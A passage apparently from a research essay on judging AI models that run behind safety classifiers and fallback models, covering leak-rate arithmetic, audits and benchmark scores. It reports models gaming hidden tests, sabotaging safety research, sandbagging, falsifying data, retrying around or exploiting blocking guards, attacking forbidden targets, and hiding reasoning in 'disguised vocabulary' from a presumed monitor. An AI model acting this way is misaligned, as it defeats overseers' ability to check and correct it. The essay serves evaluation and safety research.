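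The 84.3% is the guarded system's score, not the main model's, because another model finished a fifth of the trials. Excluding those trials wouldn't give us the main model's score. If the guard tends to interrupt harder trials, the main model will score higher on the remaining ones than it would on the full set. The 84.3% is still the right figure to publish as a description of what a customer gets. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release, names both models when it says that "Claude Fable 5 set to max effort with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8" came top of an independent ranking of models.

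When the guard never fires, Anthropic instead attributes the result to the underlying model. The testing company Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business, and no request fell back to Opus. Anthropic therefore says in a system card footnote that this was entirely a test of the underlying Mythos 5 model. This is Frankfurt's subtraction, which leaves out an intervener that played no part in the result. Other results suggest that the subtraction is usually safe. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, Mythos scored 80.3% and Fable 80%, and on a test of using a computer's graphical interface, both scored 85.0%.

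Users who don't know about the guard can easily blame the model for the guard's effects. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that many people thought Fable 5 had become stupider when it returned in July. Within a day, an outside testing firm found that the weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus. The blog also reports a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which Anthropic this time explained in a footnote.

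Blame can also be misplaced in the other direction. Anthropic ran its behavioural tests on Fable 5.1 with the guards on and found that falling back to a less aligned model made the system's behaviour slightly less aligned, although that model was also less capable of giving dangerous help. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the system ran on the fallback model. Someone who saw only the transcripts might conclude that the attacks had worked on Fable. Anthropic now also uses more than one fallback model, sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

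### Influence without firing

The footnote about the vending machines assumes that a guard that didn't fire had no effect. A classifier that only reads text doesn't change the calculations within a single exchange if it doesn't fire, but it may have influenced what led to that exchange.

If a classifier fired earlier in the conversation and Opus answered, Fable presumably reads Opus's answer when it next responds. If Fable then refuses, the refusal could be partly a reaction to what Opus wrote. This could happen even if the user has asked for nothing suspicious, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. So before calling a guard idle, we need to know that it was idle for the whole conversation, not only for the last message.

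A guard can also influence a model during training. Suppose a company runs its classifier on a model's training answers and lowers the reward whenever the classifier fires. The model learns to avoid answers that the classifier flags. Months later, the model refuses a request. The classifier doesn't fire, but its use in training is part of why the model refused.

Models adapt to whatever checks their work. In Mythos 5's training, Anthropic found cases in which the model chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch rather than by what the task asked for. When researchers used steering to suppress the model's internal sense of being graded, it communicated differently in coding tasks. Those graders are not guards, but a guard that affected the reward could influence a model in the same kind of way.

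This is a real exception to the claim that an idle guard explains nothing. It does less damage to the view that the refusal is the model's own. Imagine that Black had been Jones's schoolteacher and had brought him up to dislike a certain politician. Black would help to explain Jones's vote, but Jones would still be voting for his own reasons, with nobody interfering on the day. Frankfurt needs Black to stay out of the decision, and he doesn't need Black to have stayed out of Jones's life. (Some philosophers think that a sufficiently manipulative upbringing does undermine responsibility, and training is a good deal more thorough than any upbringing.)

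The guard can affect the main model even if the model is never exposed to it, because developers may do less safety training when they have a guard. Suppose a company will accept one leak for every 10,000 dangerous requests. Without a guard, it has to train the model until the model complies with only one in 10,000. With a guard that misses one harmful answer in 100, it can stop training once the model complies with one in 100, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If it stops there, the model complies with 100 times as many dangerous requests as the company would have allowed without the guard.

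Nothing Anthropic or OpenAI has published shows either company doing this on purpose, and OpenAI deliberately keeps its biology refusals and classifiers separate. There are hints of how it could happen gradually. Mythos 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models in some respects. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its consumer site, and said it was working on a training fix for future models. A fix outside the weights is quicker than retraining, and once it works, retraining is less urgent.

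This kind of influence makes refusal less likely. If a model refuses even though the guard let its developers stop training early, we can hardly say that it refused because of the guard. But we should be less confident that it will refuse the next request. This gives the suspicious view some support, because a guard can help create the disposition that it then hides.

### What the model believes about its guard

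Black keeps his plans secret, so Jones can't take them into account, but guards are public knowledge. Fable 5.1's training data run to June 2026, when Fable 5's classifiers were in the news, so the model may well have been trained on reports about them. A company can also describe a guard in the system prompt.

Information about a guard could make a model more or less careful. Signs that someone is monitoring it may lead it to behave better than it otherwise would, just as a speed camera makes drivers more careful because it punishes them for speeding. But if there are signs that a filter will catch its mistakes, the model may take fewer precautions, just as automatic braking might make drivers less careful because it protects them from the results.

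A model's belief that a guard is present can change its behaviour even when there is no guard. Anthropic describes an accident in which several Mythos 5 agents, set to solve mathematics problems, ended up sharing files and computing resources and began shutting down one another's processes. Some of them wrongly concluded that a guardrail was scanning their private reasoning for forbidden keywords and killing processes when it found any, so they decided to write in a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic saw this only once, in a broken set-up. Monitoring has also caught rare cases of models trying to work around real classifiers.

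Evidence about the opposite effect, carelessness, comes from models that think nothing they do is real. Such a model is in roughly the same position as one that trusts a perfect guard, since both believe they can't harm anyone. In Andon Labs' simulated business, with its guards on and idle, Fable 5 proposed fixing prices with its competitors while describing this as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation". It once reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were part of the simulation. But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure. Believing that nobody could get hurt seems to have weakened some of its scruples but not others.

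The effect also differs between models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to act dangerously once convinced it was in a simulation.

A model doesn't always say what it believes about its situation. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into ordinary language to study an early version of Mythos 5.1, mostly on transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as worrying. In some, the readout suggested that the model thought the scenario was fake and meant to test whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. In others, the model seemed to think it was being evaluated, never mentioned it and behaved well. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common either pattern is. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos 5, said there was some evidence that models can act on such awareness without putting it into words, but thought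 it unclear how far they can do so.

For responsibility, what counts is the belief and not the guard, because Beckers's degree of responsibility uses the agent's own probabilities. Let p be the probability, by the model's lights, that a guard is there, and q the probability that such a guard would catch a harmful answer. If a harmful answer would certainly get through otherwise, the model's degree of responsibility for the safe outcome is

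d = (1 − pq) + α

where α is again the weight given to causing the outcome. The real guard doesn't appear in this formula. If the guard is as secret as Black, p is 0 and the model gets the full 1 + α, however good the guard is. If the model thinks there is an even chance of a guard that catches 95% of harmful answers, d falls to 0.525 + α. And if it is certain of such a guard when none exists, d is only 0.05 + α, even though its refusal was the only thing between the user and the protocol. That last result is awkward for anyone who wants the degree to measure how much good the refusal did, but it fits the idea that credit depends on what an agent took itself to be doing.

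Belief in a guard also changes which reasons can explain a refusal. Suppose a chemist is asked to write a nerve gas recipe on paper that everyone knows will be burned immediately. She may refuse, but she can't sensibly say she is doing it to save lives. Similarly, a model that is certain the guard is perfect can't be refusing in order to keep the protocol from the user. If it still refuses, it must be for some other reason, such as a rule, an unwillingness to take part or a reaction to the word "virus". If preventing harm was its only reason to refuse, it should become indifferent to whether it complies, which is worrying in case the guard fails.

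Developers could test for this effect by switching the guard off and giving the model the same dangerous requests under three system prompts that differ only in what they say about a filter. One doesn't mention a filter, one says that a reliable filter checks every answer, and one says that there is no filter. If the model refuses equally often under all three, its belief about a guard probably has little effect on its refusals. If it refuses less often when told about the filter, some of its caution depends on thinking that nobody else will catch the mistake. The result would mean little if the model didn't believe the prompt, so developers would also need to check what it believed, preferably by reading its activations as well as asking it.

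## What evaluators can learn about a model behind a guard

Only the developer and those working with it can switch a guard off. Everyone else has to judge the main model by what gets past the guard. The four views also disagree about what the model would do without the guard. Anyone who thinks a refusal is the model's own expects the model to keep refusing if the guard breaks, while anyone who suspects the guard is masking a harmful disposition expects harmful outputs. A test of the guarded product can give the same result in either case.

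### Two products with one leak rate

Let m be the chance that the main model produces a harmful output when someone makes a dangerous request. This is a *propensity*, which means how likely the model is to behave in a certain way in given circumstances, as opposed to whether it is able to. Let g be the chance that the guard catches a harmful output. Such an output escapes only if the model produces it and the guard then misses it, so

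leak rate = m(1 − g)

Suppose two companies each sell a chatbot, one called Loose and the other Tight. Loose has a badly trained model and an excellent guard, while Tight has a well-trained model and a mediocre guard.

| | Loose | Tight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model produces a harmful output (m) | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Chance that the guard catches it (g) | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Leak rate | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

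Both products currently leak one harmful output per 5,000 dangerous requests, although Loose's model complies with such requests a hundred times as often as Tight's. If each guard's miss rate rose by one percentage point, Loose's leak rate would be eleven times as high, at 0.20 × 0.011 = 0.0022, while Tight's would rise by only a tenth, to 0.00022. If someone bypassed the guards, Loose would comply with one dangerous request in five and Tight with one in 500.

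### What a clean test is worth

Suppose evaluators send a guarded product 10,000 dangerous requests and get no harmful output. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. So the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 0.0003. (The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

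This is good news about the product but says much less about the model. If the guard catches 99% of harmful outputs, then

m ≤ 0.0003 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.03

The model might therefore comply with three in every hundred dangerous requests. The same clean run with the guard off would have set a limit of 0.0003 on m. The guard has made the test a hundred times weaker, and the evaluators would need a million requests to reach the same limit with the guard on.

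The better the guard, the less the test reveals about the model. With g = 0.999, the limit on m is 0.3. Once g exceeds 0.9997, there is no limit, because even a model that complied with every dangerous request would have at least a 5% chance of passing. Frankfurt avoids this problem by telling his readers what Jones is thinking. Someone who saw only the act, and knew that Black was infallible, could not tell whether Black had needed to force Jones.

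Some results from real tests would have been easy to miss behind a guard. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, and OpenAI reports that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If a guard had caught 90% of those cases, 1.7 would have remained on average, and Apollo would have had about an 18% chance of seeing none. If the guard had caught 99%, that chance would have been about 84%.

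### What guard logs restore

Evaluators can recover much of this lost information if the guard logs every firing. Suppose each company sends its own product 10,000 dangerous requests. On average, two harmful outputs get past each guard, but Loose's guard fires 1,998 times and Tight's fires 18 times.

Adding the caught outputs to the leaked ones gives 2,000 for Loose and 20 for Tight, so the companies can work out m without knowing g. They can also estimate g, but only roughly, because so few outputs leaked. A guard that caught 18 of 20 harmful outputs may have a true miss rate between about 1% and 32%.

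A log with no firings can be almost as informative as a test without the guard. If 10,000 dangerous requests all reach the model, nothing leaks and the guard never fires, then the model produced no output that was recognised as harmful, and m is again below about 0.0003. Each request is an instance of Frankfurt's idle case, so the guard doesn't help explain any of the refusals, but the log as a whole is good evidence that the model can do without the guard.

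False positives make logs harder to read. Let h be the chance that the guard fires on a harmless output, such as a refusal that mentions the virus by name. The share of requests on which the guard fires is then

f = m·g + (1 − m)·h

which we can rearrange to get

m = (f − h) / (g − h)

If h is 0.005, Tight's guard will fire about 68 times instead of 18, because it will also raise about 50 false alarms. If the company knows that h is 0.005, it can still calculate that m is 0.002. But if h is really 0.003, the same 68 firings mean that m is 0.0042, more than twice as high, and if h is 0.0068, they are all false alarms. False positives distort the evidence most for good models. Loose's log hardly changes, because it gains only 40 false alarms on top of 1,998 real catches.

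Evaluators can read the outputs a guard stopped, and a person can usually tell a laboratory protocol from a refusal. However, a classifier that scores an answer as it streams stops it based on a prediction of what will follow, so the log may contain only two harmless sentences and a high score. To find out whether the prediction was right, developers would have to let the model finish the answer in a safe environment.

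Evaluators can learn less about a model from logs of ordinary traffic than from logs of tests, because dangerous requests are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose a product handles a million exchanges, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and the model complies with 20 of those. A guard with g = 0.95 catches 19. If it also fires on one harmless exchange in 2,000, it adds about 500 false alarms, so only about one firing in 27 is a real catch. Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. A high count of firings on such a product could reflect the guard's tuning far more than the model's behaviour.

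### Requests that never reach the model

When an input classifier stops a request, the main model never receives it, so a log can record the request but not how the model would have responded. Suppose a classifier stops 9,000 of 10,000 dangerous requests, and the model responds to the other 1,000, producing two harmful outputs. The model's rate of harmful outputs on the requests it received is 0.002. Without the classifier, its rate on all 10,000 could have been as low as 0.0002, if it had refused all 9,000 stopped requests, or as high as 0.9002, if it had complied with all of them.

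Evaluators also can't assume that the model would have treated the 9,000 like the 1,000, because the classifier doesn't choose at random. It probably stops the most blatant requests and lets through the well-disguised ones, which a trained model is less likely to recognise as dangerous, and this would make the model look worse than it is. But the classifier could equally be stopping requests in some technical field where the model fails to recognise danger, and then the model would look better than it is.

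Developers can fill the gap by replaying the blocked requests to the main model with the guard off. A method that OpenAI uses to forecast how a new model will behave would suit this. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation as it was, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write the next turn, with another model simulating the software tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned. The replays were fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the original from a pair, it wrongly picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

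### Where a constant catch rate misleads

The formula treats g as one number, but a real guard catches some harmful outputs more easily than others. This matters most when the same disguise fools both the model and the guard. Suppose that 90% of dangerous requests are plain and 10% are well disguised:

| Request | Share of requests | m | g | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |
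| Disguised | 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The average m is 0.0209 and the average g is 0.9491. Multiplying the averages gives a leak rate of 0.0209 × 0.0509, or about 0.0011. The true rate is about 0.0100, more than nine times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the disguised requests. In general,

true leak rate = (average m) × (1 − average g) − Cov(m, g)

where Cov(m, g) is the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is negative when the guard is weakest on the requests where the model is weakest too, and subtracting a negative number raises the leak rate. Developers who train the refusals and the classifiers separately, as OpenAI does in biology, are trying to keep this term small.

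Attackers make the problem worse because they look for requests on which m is high and g is low. Even an attacker who learned nothing from failure would probably succeed eventually, since a leak rate of 0.0002 gives a 63% chance of at least one leak in 5,000 attempts. For this reason, OpenAI also tests Astra against automated attackers that adapt over several turns, and counts the model as passing only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. These tests leave out the production classifiers, so their results depend only on m.

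An agent can also try again after the guard has blocked it. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a second model called Auto-review checks certain commands. When it blocks one, it sends the main model an instruction not to attempt anything substantially similar. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, nearly always by retrying something similar, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited a badly configured guard. Astra never tried to get around the block. With a model like Sol, the guard has to catch each new attempt, not just the first.

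The propensity m isn't constant either. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions didn't say whether the internet was in bounds. According to OpenAI, this fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. A single figure for m therefore describes only a particular mixture of circumstances, including what the model believes about its guard.

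A model could also misbehave too rarely for testing to detect. If it produced a harmful output once in 100,000 requests, a test of 10,000 requests would miss this about 90% of the time, even without a guard, while ten million real requests would produce about 100 harmful outputs. To check whether its models could do this deliberately, Anthropic asks them to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, exactly 1% of the time. Mythos 5.1 took the action only when the prompt supplied a random string or told the model to make one up. When it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. This is mildly reassuring, since a model that can't act rarely on purpose would find it hard to hide from testers this way.

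### What "no safeguards" means

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by testing the main model directly, and both Anthropic and OpenAI do. In each section of its report on the 5.1 models, Anthropic tests either Mythos 5.1, to learn about the underlying model, or Fable 5.1, to learn what ordinary users get.

The report's statement that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards" presumably describes the set-up that Anthropic uses for most of its tests, with no classifier between the model and the evaluator. The product that vetted customers use does have safeguards, though they are looser than Fable's. In one audit, for example, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 with every classifier except the ones for cybersecurity.

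Even then, the phrase doesn't cover the refusals that Anthropic trained into the weights. Just before it, the report also describes a helpful-only version of the model as having no safeguards. The released model without its guards still has its trained refusals, while the helpful-only version lacks most of them. A result for "Mythos 5.1" could thus come from the bare model or from the product with most of its classifiers running, and a result for a model "without safeguards" could come from a version that only a few testing programmes can use.

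OpenAI runs its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough. It says that its jailbreak tests measure only one layer of protection.

OpenAI also cautions against reading too much into a test in which a model does nothing wrong, even with the guards off. It gave its models the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted a second, forbidden target in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI rightly notes that the test involved only two planted services, so a rate of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. More runs wouldn't help much, because they would only show more precisely how Astra treats those two services.

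### Audits with the guards on

Anthropic has also published audits of the guarded systems. In the audit for Fable 5, an investigator model tried to get three Claude models to cooperate with misuse, each behind the classifiers Anthropic was using in early June. It ran about 440 investigations per model, of at most 50 actions each. Fable 5 seemed less open to misuse than Opus 4.8 or the older Sonnet 4.6. But in more than half of Fable 5's transcripts, some requests fell back to Opus 4.8, so Opus wrote part of what the judge model scored as Fable's behaviour.

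This makes it hard to attribute Fable's advantage to its weights. In Anthropic's main audit, which tested the bare model in about 2,900 investigations, Mythos 5 was about as open to misuse as Opus 4.8. Fable's advantage therefore probably came from its extra classifiers, although the comparison is rough because the two audits used different scenarios and partly different investigators.

Anthropic also counted how often the classifiers fired per turn, per investigation and per branch (the investigator could rewind a conversation and take it in another direction). These rates can differ greatly for the same guard. If a classifier has a 2% chance of firing on each turn, it has a 64% chance of firing at least once in 50 turns. The classifiers could therefore fire in "more than half of transcripts" even if Fable wrote nearly all of the replies. Because the classifiers can fire on the request,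 a block rate mostly shows how suspicious the investigator's messages looked, not how often Fable would have complied.

The audit of Fable 5.1 used about 720 conversations in which the investigator also simulated any tool results. Fable ran with all its classifiers and with fallback. Mythos ran without the cybersecurity classifiers, and its other classifiers could block a request but not pass it to another model. Anthropic attributes Mythos's slightly higher score for forbidden hacking to the missing classifiers. In the same audit, fallback to a less aligned model made Fable's behaviour slightly worse.

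It may seem odd that a guard can make a system behave worse. Let s be the share of dangerous requests that the guard hands over, and m′ the fallback model's own chance of giving a harmful answer. If we ignore any guard on the answers themselves, and assume that the guard doesn't pick out requests that either model handles unusually well or badly, then

rate of harmful answers = (1 − s)·m + s·m′

which is higher than m whenever m′ is. With the invented figures m = 0.002, m′ = 0.01 and s = 0.5, the rate is 0.006, so the guard has tripled it.

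But this count doesn't measure how harmful each answer is. The fallback model is also less capable, and Anthropic notes that at scores this low, the misuse categories largely measure whether a model is willing to give slight help. Three vague answers from a weaker model may help a poisoner less than one excellent answer from Fable. So fallback could raise the audit score and still make the product safer.

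### Removing the refusals as well

Trained refusals can hide what a model is *able* to do, much as a guard hides what it is inclined to do. In its report on the 5.1 models, Anthropic says its biology tests were prone to this. A model that refuses part of the work gets a low score for knowledge it may well have, so Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot for several of the tests.

Refusals can lower a model's test scores enough to affect safety decisions. In one test, the model had to plan the whole process of acquiring a dangerous virus, and Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one version and 0.87 on another. If refusals had lowered both scores by a tenth, they would have been about 0.73 and 0.78, below the threshold.

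However, a helpful-only model has different weights from the released model, and in this case it came from an earlier stage of training. Anthropic found that it still occasionally refused or underperformed on some of the biology tasks. The experts who worked with it also complained of overconfident plans and of figures that turned out to be guesses, and Anthropic thinks these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. So even tests of this version may underestimate what the model can do.

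The developers also have to consider *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Anthropic had a model read 500 transcripts from the helpful-only biology tests and 300 from tests of hacking, and it found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. (OpenAI has found that Astra can sandbag without detection when told to, so a check of this kind is worth something but not a great deal.)

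Helpful-only tests show what a thief could do with the weights after training the refusals out of them, or what a user could do with a perfect jailbreak. We can't infer anything about m from these tests, because a helpful-only model's 0.87 is no evidence of how often the released model would answer the same questions.

### What outside testers can see

Independent testers had great difficulty testing Fable 5 in June 2026 because they had the same access as everyone else. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how they coped. Testers who used Anthropic's Claude Code program had to search a separate log for the tasks Opus 4.8 had answered. Those who used the API could either count a blocked question as a failure or send it to Opus. Mythos 5 wasn't publicly available, so they couldn't test the model without Fable's full set of classifiers.

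The choice between these methods could greatly change a result. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable came second with 93.18% when Opus answered the blocked questions, but 94th with 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. If both figures come from the same run, Opus supplied 37.62 points of the higher score. Neither score measures Fable's own ability, because nobody knows how Fable would have done on the questions it didn't receive. On Vals AI's overall index, where few questions set off the classifiers, the two methods gave 75.14% and 74.92%.

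Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, uses a better method, comparing all the models on the tasks that Fable completed without a switch. Fable passed 22.8% of these, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The comparison is fair because every model faced the same tasks, but it only covers tasks that the classifier didn't flag. On the tasks that switched to Opus partway through, the pass rate was 17.6%. The article gives an overall pass rate of 22.0% and says that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. If 35% of the tasks had switched, the overall rate would be about 21.0%, so some of these figures probably cover slightly different sets of tasks.

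Artificial Analysis combined the two models' answers in its index, including every fallback to Opus, which happened on about 8% of tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic stores prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

Testers whom the developer invites can learn much more. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute an unreleased version of Mythos 5 with its full chain of thought, and access to the probabilities that the model assigned to certain words. When the institute asked Mythos 5 to help with AI safety research, the model never sabotaged the work. But when the institute started it partway through a record in which it seemed to have already begun sabotaging the work, it actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The institute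 wasn't sure what this means for real use, where a model may never be in that position, but ordinary conversations would have shown only the first result.

Anthropic says it gives some outside evaluators versions of the 5.1 models with the harmlessness training, without it, or both. This access lets evaluators distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, if they also know which classifiers were running.

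Testing a model without its guard rules out the guard as the explanation for a clean result, but the model may still have behaved well because it suspected a test. Apollo had three days with Astra, two of them with high-volume access and a visible chain of thought. The model's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. OpenAI reports Apollo's view that, given this awareness and the short time available, low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about alignment either way.

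### The case for testing the product

There is a good argument that evaluators should measure the guarded system instead of trying to get behind the guard, because the guarded system is what users meet. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score taken without the classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't reach.

Testing the whole product also measures the leak rate directly, so evaluators don't have to estimate m and g separately and assume that the model and guard fail independently. In the example with plain and disguised requests, multiplying the averages underestimated the leak rate by a factor of nine, while a large enough test of the product would have given the right figure. Such a test also includes the effects of fallback and of mistakes in the surrounding code, like the one that once let through up to 128 tokens after a flag.

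For anyone deciding whether a product is safe to use today, this argument seems correct. It also fits the view that the whole guarded system is what refuses. But the result applies only until some part of the system changes, and guards change often. For example, Anthropic decided that Fable 5.1's classifiers would let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, while still blocking the other risky kinds of hacking that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. If a guard used to intercept requests to find vulnerabilities, earlier tests of the product are poor evidence about how the model handles them.

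Anthropic also uses the same weights in Mythos 5.1 and in Claude Security, a code-scanning tool it offers to all Enterprise plan customers. A leak rate for Fable doesn't apply to either product, but a good estimate of m, with the circumstances stated, is at least a starting point.

An OpenAI test provides some evidence of how much a surrounding system can reduce the differences between models. The test ran several models in simulated offices, with and without written instructions on when to ask the user for permission. These instructions work through the model itself, so they aren't a guard, but they are easy to add and remove. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With them, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Someone who saw only the second pair of rates would know that Astra caused less harm, but would badly underestimate how much more Sol depended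 on the instructions.

So the product test and the model test don't compete, because they answer different questions:

| What evaluators test | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The product, with every guard and any fallback | How often do users get harmful answers, and how good are the useful ones? | How much of the safety comes from the model |
| The product, together with its guard logs | How often did the guard have to step in? | What the model would have done with requests blocked on arrival |
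| The main model with the guards off | How often does the model itself comply? | Whether its harmful outputs would reach anyone |
| The main model with the guards off, on matched dangerous and harmless requests | Does the model refuse because of the danger? | Whether it will do so in circumstances unlike the test |
| A helpful-only version | What could the model do for someone who got past its refusals? | How often the released model refuses |

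A developer could let outsiders answer the first three questions about itself and its rivals by publishing a few figures from one large test: the number of dangerous requests sent, requests stopped on arrival, harmful drafts caught, and harmful outputs leaked, plus the result of replaying the stopped requests to the model without the guard. Loose and Tight would have the same leak count, but readers could tell them apart by the other figures.
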